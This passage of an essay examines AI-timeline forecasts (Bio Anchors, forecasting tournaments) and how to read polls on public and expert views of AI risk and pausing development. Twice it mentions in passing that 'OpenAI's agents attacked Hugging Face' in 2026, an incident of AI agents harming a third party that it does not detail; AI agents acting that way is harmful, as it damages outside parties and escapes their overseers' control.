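Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and when somebody could afford it. She couldn't measure the computation needed directly, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computation done by a human brain. The most extreme was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ basic arithmetic operations. She took a weighted average of the resulting estimates, then projected how quickly spending would rise, chips would get cheaper and training methods would improve. The forecast was a wide distribution centred on the early 2050s. According to one LessWrong commenter, it gave AGI roughly a 25% chance of arriving by 2040.

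Commenters in the thread corrected both sides. Yudkowsky had dated the report to 2021 and had said that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Carlsmith's 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build a narrower kind of system, one that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how gaining power would affect them. Yudkowsky accepted the corrections. A critic then wrongly complained that Yudkowsky had made no public prediction of his own. In a December 2021 essay, Yudkowsky had refused to name a year but admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. One reader took that to mean between 2040 and 2045.

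If Yudkowsky's median was 2040, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then and Cotra gave it 25%. Its arrival by 2040 would double the odds in favour of his forecast over hers, so someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust his twice as much as hers. That is modest evidence for a charge of systematically bad thinking. An arrival by 2030 would probably count more heavily against Cotra's forecast, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for 2030, so nobody can calculate how much more.

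As of late 2026, Cotra's median forecast, in the 2050s, looks far too late. Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) that most current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that AI systems were close to handling tasks that take a person a day. In November the evaluator METR reported that public models could handle tasks that take a person 27 hours. AGI hasn't arrived, so the forecast hasn't strictly been proved wrong, but researchers can already check its inputs.

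Alexander, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, found that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Her large error was expecting training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that the effective computing power available for training would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needed a trillion times more effective computing power than was available in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

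Whether this was bias or bad luck depends partly on where the 30% came from. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a system nobody has built. In the simplified calculation above, using 68% would have cut the wait from 22 years to 18. Her adjustment therefore accounts for nearly four of the ten lost years, and the study and the smaller errors account for the rest.

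The adjustment went in the direction that Yudkowsky's theory predicts. But Cotra explained her reasons, said she had spent less time on this input than on the others, and expected many readers to change it. She was pointing out the weakest part of her argument, which people don't usually do when they are hiding a conclusion they had already chosen.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the method was at fault. Over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the paper says that a process in which people took this number seriously was detached from reality. It adds that an economist whose forecasts allowed for both the Second Coming and an alien landing would not become trustworthy just because the two cancelled out. This is a good reason to distrust the report, but it doesn't explain the late date, because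 Alexander found that keeping only the human-brain anchor hardly changes the result.

There is some direct evidence about social pressure at Open Philanthropy. A researcher with some inside knowledge, replying to Yudkowsky's December post, conceded that the organisation's view in 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. The researcher had also once asked the funder's staff for their view on a question, and they refused to answer because they didn't want the people they funded to copy them. An engineer who had worked on Open Philanthropy's next model, which moved the median to 2043, said that its basic argument had been in place since December 2021. That was before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Yudkowsky's theory is that short timelines became respectable only after its release.

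Open Philanthropy may also have been moderate only by the standards of the safety community. In the late 2010s, most people assumed that AGI was a very long way off, while Open Philanthropy was spending money on the possibility that it would come within two decades.

The LessWrong writer John Wentworth defended the charge of bad method by comparing it to mathematics. When a counterexample overturns an accepted proof, mathematicians find a mistake that anyone could have seen earlier, and they are right to ask why nobody did. Another commenter objected that people who found the question hard in 2020 should admit it rather than rewrite their memories because someone now calls the answer obvious. To settle such disputes, a third proposed that people who call a forecast obviously false beforehand should get extra credit if it fails and extra blame if it succeeds, a rule by which Yudkowsky earned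 credit in 2021.

Yudkowsky gets credit more for the direction of his forecast than for his reasons. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but instead the existing approach improved faster than she had assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* disputes this, because letting models reason for longer before they answer looks like the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky has also made wrong forecasts. A commenter on Shlegeris's post recalled him expecting AI to go from being almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that high confidence in such a sudden jump was already unreasonable in the early 2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps.

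### Scoring many forecasts at once

One report can't show whether moderate people forecast badly in general. A tournament in 2022 gives a better test, because 169 superforecasters (people with excellent records on other subjects) and specialists answered the same questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table gives the average chance that each group had assigned to what happened.

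| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, the calmer group, underestimated it more. This doesn't prove bias, because the same general progress in AI lay behind all four events. If the events had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the specialists'. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal each group's lowest probability, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists. A single wrong belief about the pace of AI could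 have caused most of the error, much as it did in Cotra's report.

The specialists were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists overestimated it by more. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The specialists may simply have expected more change in everything, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on hydrogen.

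The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by roughly one standard deviation. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero, so the results don't support the idea that accurate people hold either moderate or extreme views about catastrophe.

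A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction is more likely to be biased than one who misses once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated AI's test scores in the first year. In the second year the researchers did better, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. This suggests that the superforecasters had a persistent bias about AI and that knowing the field helped the researchers correct theirs. The result fits what Shlegeris says about informed company, though the researchers may have learned from the published results rather than from one another.

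Epoch AI's newer *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a very different group, 421 people mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most technical tests, such as 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems where the best AI scored 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and on annualised revenue for three leading companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion), and too high on the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2% against about 0.6%).

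Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. Nobody sorted the forecasters by whether they worked with AI companies, so the results don't directly test Shlegeris's claim. But Cotra, who is part of the dispute, finished third out of 421. If the habits behind Bio Anchors had ruined her judgement, she should have done worse.

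In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made in January for the whole year already looked "much too conservative". A critic could reasonably call her repeated underestimates a pattern, but it isn't unique to moderates. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey, most of whom saw a serious risk of catastrophe and expected it soon, had also underestimated how fast the companies would grow.

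## How a representative poll corrects the view from a social circle

A guess about what other people think is much easier to check than a forecast, whose error may not be known for years. Somebody can ask people what they think, but one's own friends are a poor sample.

A sample can mislead in two ways. Random error is bad luck in who happens to turn up. If a pollster picks n people at random from a population in which a share p holds some view, the 95% margin of error is

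1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95 of every 100 random samples give a result within the margin of error of the true share. The margin is widest when the true share is 50%, at about 14 percentage points for a sample of 50 and 3 points for a sample of 1,000. Halving the margin requires a sample four times as large, so pollsters seldom pay for samples much larger than one or two thousand people.

Selection bias arises when people with some views are likelier to turn up than others. If you are k times as likely to meet a person who holds a view as a person who doesn't, the share of your circle that holds it will be about

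kp / (kp + 1 − p).

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of US adults agreed that AI is developing too fast. The table shows what people with different social circles would see if that figure is right.

| How likely you are to meet someone who thinks AI is too fast, relative to others (k) | Share of your circle that thinks so |
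|---|---|
| 4 times | 88% |
| 2 times | 78% |
| Equally | 64% |
| Half | 47% |
| A quarter | 31% |
| A tenth | 15% |

The number of friends doesn't appear in the formula. An engineer with a k of a quarter and 2,000 acquaintances would see 31%, give or take 2 points, which is precise but wrong. A random sample of only 50 strangers would usually give a figure between 51% and 77%.

The formula is simpler when written in odds, because the odds in the circle are k times the odds in the population. Daniel, the imaginary engineer, lives in a country where 40% of adults want a pause or a ban, but only 10% of his circle do. Those are odds of 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, so his k is one-sixth. For Ruth, the protest organiser, k is 3.5.

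Daniel could correct the bias with arithmetic if he knew his k, but he can't work it out from his circle alone. A good pollster tries to keep k close to 1 by choosing people in a way unrelated to their opinions, such as picking home addresses at random.

### Two arguments that needed a poll

In September 2023 campaigners planned a protest at Meta's San Francisco office because Meta published the weights of its AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone download a model and remove its safeguards. In the LessWrong thread *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, someone asked what would happen if the other side held protests with ten times as many people. A commenter answered that the general public was much more opposed to AI progress than in favour of it. The commenter thought this was probably less true in the Bay Area, but would have been surprised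 if the sides were close to equal there, and very surprised if supporters of AI progress outnumbered opponents ten to one.

That was good reasoning about which side people sympathise with. In one poll from that year, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to speed it up, a ratio of six to one. For enthusiasts to outnumber people who want a slowdown by ten to one in the Bay Area, the odds of favouring speed would have to be 60 times higher there than in the country as a whole. But turnout also depends on how much people care. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary of some 28 surveys, noted that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. If most of the majority stays at home, a few hundred enthusiasts can easily outnumber those who turn out.

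The next person in the thread had looked at the polling and had little trust in the exact numbers from a single poll. They thought several of the long questions favoured caution, but found the trend so consistent that better wording was unlikely to reverse it. Elsewhere in the discussion, one participant thought the danger of AI was too controversial for a protest to work. Someone replied that it was controversial on LessWrong and in the technology industry, but that the public wanted AI slowed and regulated. A poll can correct a social circle's view of public opinion in this way, although the one linked in the reply was by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

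The other argument took place in June 2025 in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), a long-running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused effective altruists of being too afraid of losing status to oppose the AI companies. A user called Denkenberger asked, "Have you seen any polls on this?" Denkenberger guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists would oppose a pause, at least for now, but would also dislike how the companies were racing and resisting regulation.

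Elmore replied that effective altruists in other countries might well dislike the companies, but that the people letting her down were in the Bay Area and Washington, including some who worked for Anthropic or turned down her grant applications. "Frankly they aren't the influential ones," she wrote of the rest. She and Denkenberger could both have been right, because they were describing different populations. A complaint based on a few bad experiences with grantmakers can't establish what the whole movement thinks, nor can a poll of the movement refute it.

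Two months later, after hearing people at both ends of the debate place effective altruists at the opposite end, Denkenberger (2025) put the question to the forum in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, the 39-vote poll described earlier. Of those who voted, 39% wanted AGI never built or paused immediately, so Denkenberger's guess about an immediate pause was right. Including those who wanted a pause after some future event or threshold brings the total to 60%, which would support the opposite conclusion. Neither majority is secure, because even a random sample of 39 has a margin of error of about 16 points, and this one wasn't random. The LessWrong version, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, drew only about 30 votes.

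### Asking people about their friends

One person's social circle is a poor guide to a country, but a pollster can learn a lot by asking a thousand people about theirs. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tried this before the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections, in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018). They asked people what percentage of their social contacts were likely to vote, and what percentage of those would choose each candidate.

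The method works because the errors of different circles can cancel out. In the earlier example of a country where 60% vote red, about 60% of a random sample would report circles that are 72% red, and the other 40% would report circles that are 42% red. Neither figure matches the country as a whole, but the average across the whole sample is about 60%.

In France, questions about people's social circles predicted the results better than questions about their own votes, on every measure of error. In the US, the circle questions were more accurate on the candidates' overall shares but less accurate on the gap between Clinton and Trump. They also predicted more state winners correctly, 77% against 61% in one poll and 67% against 65% in another. Complexity Science Hub's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) reports that the circle question has now done better in eight elections.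 In Austria in 2024, its average error per party was 1.9 points, compared with 3 for the question about people's own intentions.

Galesic and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each answer covers many people, which cut the random error by about a third, and some of those people would never talk to a pollster. People may find it less embarrassing to say that their friends like an unpopular candidate than to admit liking one themselves. Friends also influence each other, so a circle's views can show how a wavering voter will eventually vote.

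All this depends on choosing the respondents well. Galesic and colleagues warn that reports from a biased sample will probably give a biased average. If Daniel asked 50 colleagues about their friends, he would hear about a lot of people in the AI industry.

The pattern of friendships can also skew a poll that asks people about their friends' views. *What Do Your Friends Think?* (Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy, 2018) describes a network in which most people are blue but their only contact is red. If nine blue voters all know only the same red voter, each of them will report a circle that is 100% red, and the red voter will report one that is 100% blue. The average answer is 90% red, although only 10% of the group is red.

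Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues (2025) simulated less extreme cases in *Network topology effects on the social circle polls*. Their artificial populations had 100,000 voters, split between two options, with about 50 contacts each, and they varied the share of friendships that crossed the divide. When few friendships crossed it, people's reports about their circles closely matched their own votes, so asking about friends added little. When many did, members of the smaller camp appeared in too many circles. This happened because the model gives members of both camps the same number of friends on their own side, which leaves members of the smaller camp with more friends overall. By the model's equations, a 10-point lead looks like about 5 points if half of all friendships cross the divide, and about 9 points if 24% do.

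The circle question still beat the ordinary one in most of the simulations, but the results on real data were less clear. Palermo and colleagues reanalysed two 2016 polls, counting only Clinton and Trump supporters, and estimated that about 24% of an average person's contacts favoured the other candidate. Clinton won the two-candidate popular vote by 2.2 points. In one poll, she led by 7.9 points on the ordinary question and 8.9 on the circle question. In the other, Trump led by 4.2 points on the ordinary question and 4.0 on the circle question. A correction that had worked well in the simulations made both predictions worse.

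### How polls go wrong

Most people pollsters contact don't take part. If those who do are unusual, the selection formula applies to the poll too. Suppose 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast, and they are 1.2 times as willing to answer as everyone else. The poll would then show 68%. This 4-point error is larger than the usual margin for a sample of 1,000, but far smaller than the engineer's error of 33 points.

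Pollsters reduce this problem by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people who answer and people of the same age and education who don't. It also increases random error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, so the sample was about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. This raises the margin of error from 2.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

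Many online polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Because these members aren't chosen at random, pollsters rely almost entirely on weighting to make the sample representative, and the published margin of error is only a rough guide. People who volunteer for online surveys may also be more comfortable with technology than average, which matters for a question about AI.

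Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), between 82% and 86% of likely voters agreed with each of three statements about controlling advanced AI, including one about wanting a guaranteed off switch. Agreeing was the cautious answer each time, so this habit would have raised all three figures. A pollster can measure the effect by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

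A few people answer polls carelessly or as a joke, which could account for much of a result of 8% but hardly affects a result of 64%. Scott Alexander named the share of such answers "Lizardman's Constant", after a poll in which about 4% of people said lizard people control the world. AI Impacts suspected the rate might be higher in surveys about AI, because 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents in three 2023 surveys said AI was already smarter than humans. Some of those respondents may have interpreted the question differently, though.

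Other people answer sincerely but make up their opinion on the spot. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions several times over four years. So many switched sides on some issues, with no clear trend, that he concluded they had no real opinion and were answering almost at random. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew often lets people answer "Not sure" to questions about AI, and that about a fifth do on some questions.

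Offering a "not sure" option can change a poll's headline figure. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a 2025 survey, 67% of US adults favoured the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, support was 80%. The question also began with the statement that "some experts have proposed" a pause, with no mention that others oppose one.

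### What the wording changes

Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* gives a margin of error of 3 points for a May 2026 poll, but that margin does not cover the wording and order of the questions, which the article says can also influence the results. The surveys that AI Impacts collected in 2023 are too old to show what Americans think now, but they show how large that influence can be, because they asked about slowing AI in several ways within a single year.

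| Poll | What people chose between | For slowing | Against | For slowing, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Slow, accelerate, or keep about the same pace | 33% | 11% | 75% |
| Data for Progress | A message for slowing and one against | 56% | 35% | 62% |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether stopping or greatly slowing AI would be good | 62% | 26% | 70% |
| AI Policy Institute | Slow down or develop more quickly | 72% | 12% | 86% |
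| Ipsos | Which is the bigger risk, unchecked AI or rules that slow it | 75% | 21% | 78% |
| AI Policy Institute | Go "slowly and deliberately" or speed up, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% | 91% |

Support for slowing ranged from 33% to 82%. The lowest figure, from Public First, is misleading because only that poll offered the current pace as an answer, and 39% chose it. Among people who took a side, support ranged from 62% to 91%, with Public First's result in the middle. The remaining differences partly reflect the wording, since hardly anyone objects to being deliberate. The two highest figures in the last column came from an advocacy group, and AI Impacts cautioned that several other sponsors might also have agendas.

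In three YouGov polls that year, 58%, 56% and 80% of respondents supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About a fifth of respondents or slightly more took neither side in the first two polls, but almost everybody took a side in the third. Excluding the undecided, support was 72%, 74% and 81%, so most of the difference between the polls came from how the pollster treated people with no opinion.

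More recent work shows that people's answers depend on the alternative as well as the proposal. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could quote either figure accurately. The survey also asked two questions about banning a local data centre, with the ban worded identically in both. Support was 57% when the data centre would otherwise have no AI-specific rules and 38% when it would have safeguards.

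Background information also affects people's answers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message reduced support for regulation. A poll that opens with several questions about AI's benefits or dangers could influence later answers in the same way.

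People who answer polls about AI may be thinking of different things. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. Americans were nearly evenly split in the Ipsos poll, but far more were concerned than excited in the Pew poll. Ipsos had asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which may have brought to mind a phone's map or a shopping site. Interviews with 500 adults suggested that people were judging different kinds of AI when they answered.

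### A procedure for checking one's guess

Someone who wants to know where opinion lies can guard against most of these problems in six steps.

1. Name the population, such as US adults, effective altruists or machine-learning researchers.
2. Write down the question, including the possible answers.
3. Record a guess before looking anything up.
4. Find several recent polls of that population with different wording and different sponsors.
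5. Compare them with the guess, and look for reasons why they differ from each other.
6. Revise the estimate of where opinion lies, and give a range.

The guess has to come before looking at the polls because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they already knew the answer. It helps to compare polls from different sponsors because an organisation can choose wording that suits it. A result is more convincing if groups with opposing interests both find it.

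Elena, an imaginary engineer in San Francisco, wants to know what share of US adults think AI is developing too fast, at about the right speed or too slowly. About 31% of the people she knows say too fast. She suspects they are unusual, so she raises her estimate to 40%.

The poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026 asked almost exactly her question, and the answers were 64%, 27% and 8%. Ordinary sampling error could not explain a gap of 24 points. Selective non-response could explain it only if people who think AI is developing too fast were 2.7 times as likely to take part as everyone else, and it is hard to see why they would be.

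Elena then checks whether the result depends on the phrase "too fast". In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned and 18% were more excited. Verasight found 67% support for a pause in 2025, but the question's wording favoured yes. Elena would also like a poll that mentions the possible downsides of caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes one from February 2026, in which voters still chose rules when the question mentioned that America might lose its lead.

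Only the first of these polls asked exactly what she wanted to know, and she hasn't found one paid for by the AI industry, though it would be worth looking for one. But the wary answer was ahead in all of them, so she raises her estimate from 40% to about 60%, with a range of perhaps 55% to 70%.

Elena can also estimate her own selection bias. The figure is 31% in her circle and about 64% in the country, so her k is roughly a quarter. If 20% of her friends support some other restriction on AI, the same k implies that about half the country does. Her k will vary from one question to another, so she should treat that estimate as a better first guess and look for a poll on the restriction too.

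## Where the public and AI experts stand on AI risk

Pollsters asked Elena's question about the pace of AI many times in 2026, and most got answers close to her revised estimate. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll that Elena relied on, for which NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should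 slow down. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a somewhat lower figure, half of voters.

People can say "too fast" without thinking about extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in general, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. The positive share was 9% in the Pew and Gallup surveys, but 34% in a Quinnipiac poll from March that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. The comparison includes only surveys that recruited people at random, because opt-in panels can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its randomly recruited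 panel the same question, 3% did.

The typical American is not necessarily against AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that a majority of Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive, which makes "mixed" the median answer. But ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that most of the 2,545 adults Ipsos polled in October for ABC News and the Washington Post said AI was bad for society.

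Americans' concern about AI has not risen steadily as the systems have become more powerful. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. The June 2026 survey came a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

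The parties may have moved apart since then. In a YouGov (2026) poll in early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76% and 54%. Between the two polls, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, which could have swayed some Republicans. But the pollsters use different methods, so part of the change may not be real. Even in September, more than half of Republicans disagreed with the president about the pace.

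### How many people fear extinction

The share of Americans who fear extinction varies far more from poll to poll.

| What the pollster asked about | Who answered, in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | US adults, September | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity | Americans, September | About two-thirds saw a moderate risk |
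| Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | Americans, March | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | Registered voters, May–June | 27% said likely |

The first result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the third from YouGov. The fourth is from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 people for the magazine *The Argument*.

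These figures are compatible because far more things could threaten survival than will end it. The attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown came before the two September polls and may have raised their numbers.

None of the four results gives the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but it is a weak claim that LeCun would presumably accept too, since he thinks extinction is unlikely rather than impossible. The fourth result is more informative, because it implies that the median voter doesn't consider extinction likely. But most people who put the chance at 10%, as many AI researchers do, wouldn't consider it likely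 either, so the median voter's estimate could be above or below the researchers'.

Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about loss of control, the risk that preoccupies many safety researchers. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A researcher who argues for a pause solely because of loss of control therefore shouldn't assume that people who say "too fast" agree with that argument.

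### The median American on the policy ladder

Quinnipiac's September poll is the most useful for locating the median American, because it offered four answers about what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, which is close to step 4, a pause. Another 47% wanted them to slow down, so the median respondent was in this group. But "slow down" isn't a step on the ladder, because it doesn't specify whether companies would choose to slow down or be required to by law.

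On another question in the same poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. So at most 14% belong below step 3, mandatory testing, and about 30% belong above it, which leaves at least 56% on step 3, including the median adult. This placement is fairly secure, because support for required standards would have to fall by more than 36 points to move the median down to step 2, and support for stopping would have to rise by 20 points to move it up to step 4. But it is approximate, since Quinnipiac didn't ask whether governments should be able to block a training run.

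The public also favoured safety over speed in a survey Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that has reason to favour speed because it wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Eighty per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% wanted speed even if that meant giving up those rules. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a similar split in a Quinnipiac poll, with 81% ranking safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% the reverse.

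A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, puts the median higher. Just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, which, taken literally, would place the median American on step 4. But nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything that sounded careful. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose between a temporary ban and mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Step 3 therefore looks like the better estimate, though many people on that step would probably also accept a pause.

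It is harder to tell where the public stands on prohibition. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports an October poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These voters may not all support the Sanders–Casar ban, since people can oppose something without wanting to imprison those who do it, and some might accept superintelligence from a government laboratory or after a long delay.

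The result also shows a weakness in the ladder, which assumes that anyone who supports step 5 would also support step 4. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A person could easily agree and still want superintelligence prohibited, if they like today's chatbots but see no need for a machine that surpasses everyone. This person is on step 3 for existing AI and step 5 for superintelligence, so a poll that covers only one of the two will misplace them.

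People who want these rules don't necessarily trust anyone to run them. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which makes it hard to leave safety to those companies. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. *An AI Realist Manifesto* gives much the same doubt as a reason to keep the government out, though many voters who share that doubt still want the government involved.

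### AI researchers, company staff and effective altruists

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median was 10% when the question specified that humans had failed to control the systems.

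The same survey asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one, so the median researcher favoured the current speed. By contrast, only 8% of adults in the AP-NORC poll, and 2% in Pew's, think that AI is moving too slowly. Wanting faster progress is therefore an ordinary view among researchers but would sound extreme to most of the public. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from many countries and answered three years earlier, when AI was far weaker, and some have probably changed their minds.

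Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the two groups more directly, because Pew asked both the same questions in the second half of 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States, and found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| Answer in Pew's 2024 surveys | AI experts | US adults |
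|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

AI experts are so much more hopeful about AI than the public that a typical expert would seem naively optimistic to the public, and a typical member of the public would seem gloomy to the experts. But the two groups barely differ on regulation, so it would be a mistake to infer the experts' policy views from their enthusiasm. It's also unclear how strict a policy these experts favour, because "too little" regulation could mean the lack of a disclosure rule or the lack of a ban.

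Working in technology more generally seems to make little difference to fears of extinction. In the YouGov survey from March, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. But the industry includes web designers and help-desk staff, and few of the tech workers surveyed have probably trained a frontier model.

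There is much less evidence about the views of staff at the leading AI companies. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories are not a random sample. If 2,000 employees had seen the letter and felt free to sign, 1,100 signatures would be a majority, but if 10,000 had, it would be 11%. Some who agreed with it may have kept quiet to protect their careers, and some may have signed because their friends had. The letter does establish that wanting a slower pace is not a fringe view inside the industry, since fringe views rarely have a thousand named supporters, but it doesn't show what the median employee thinks.

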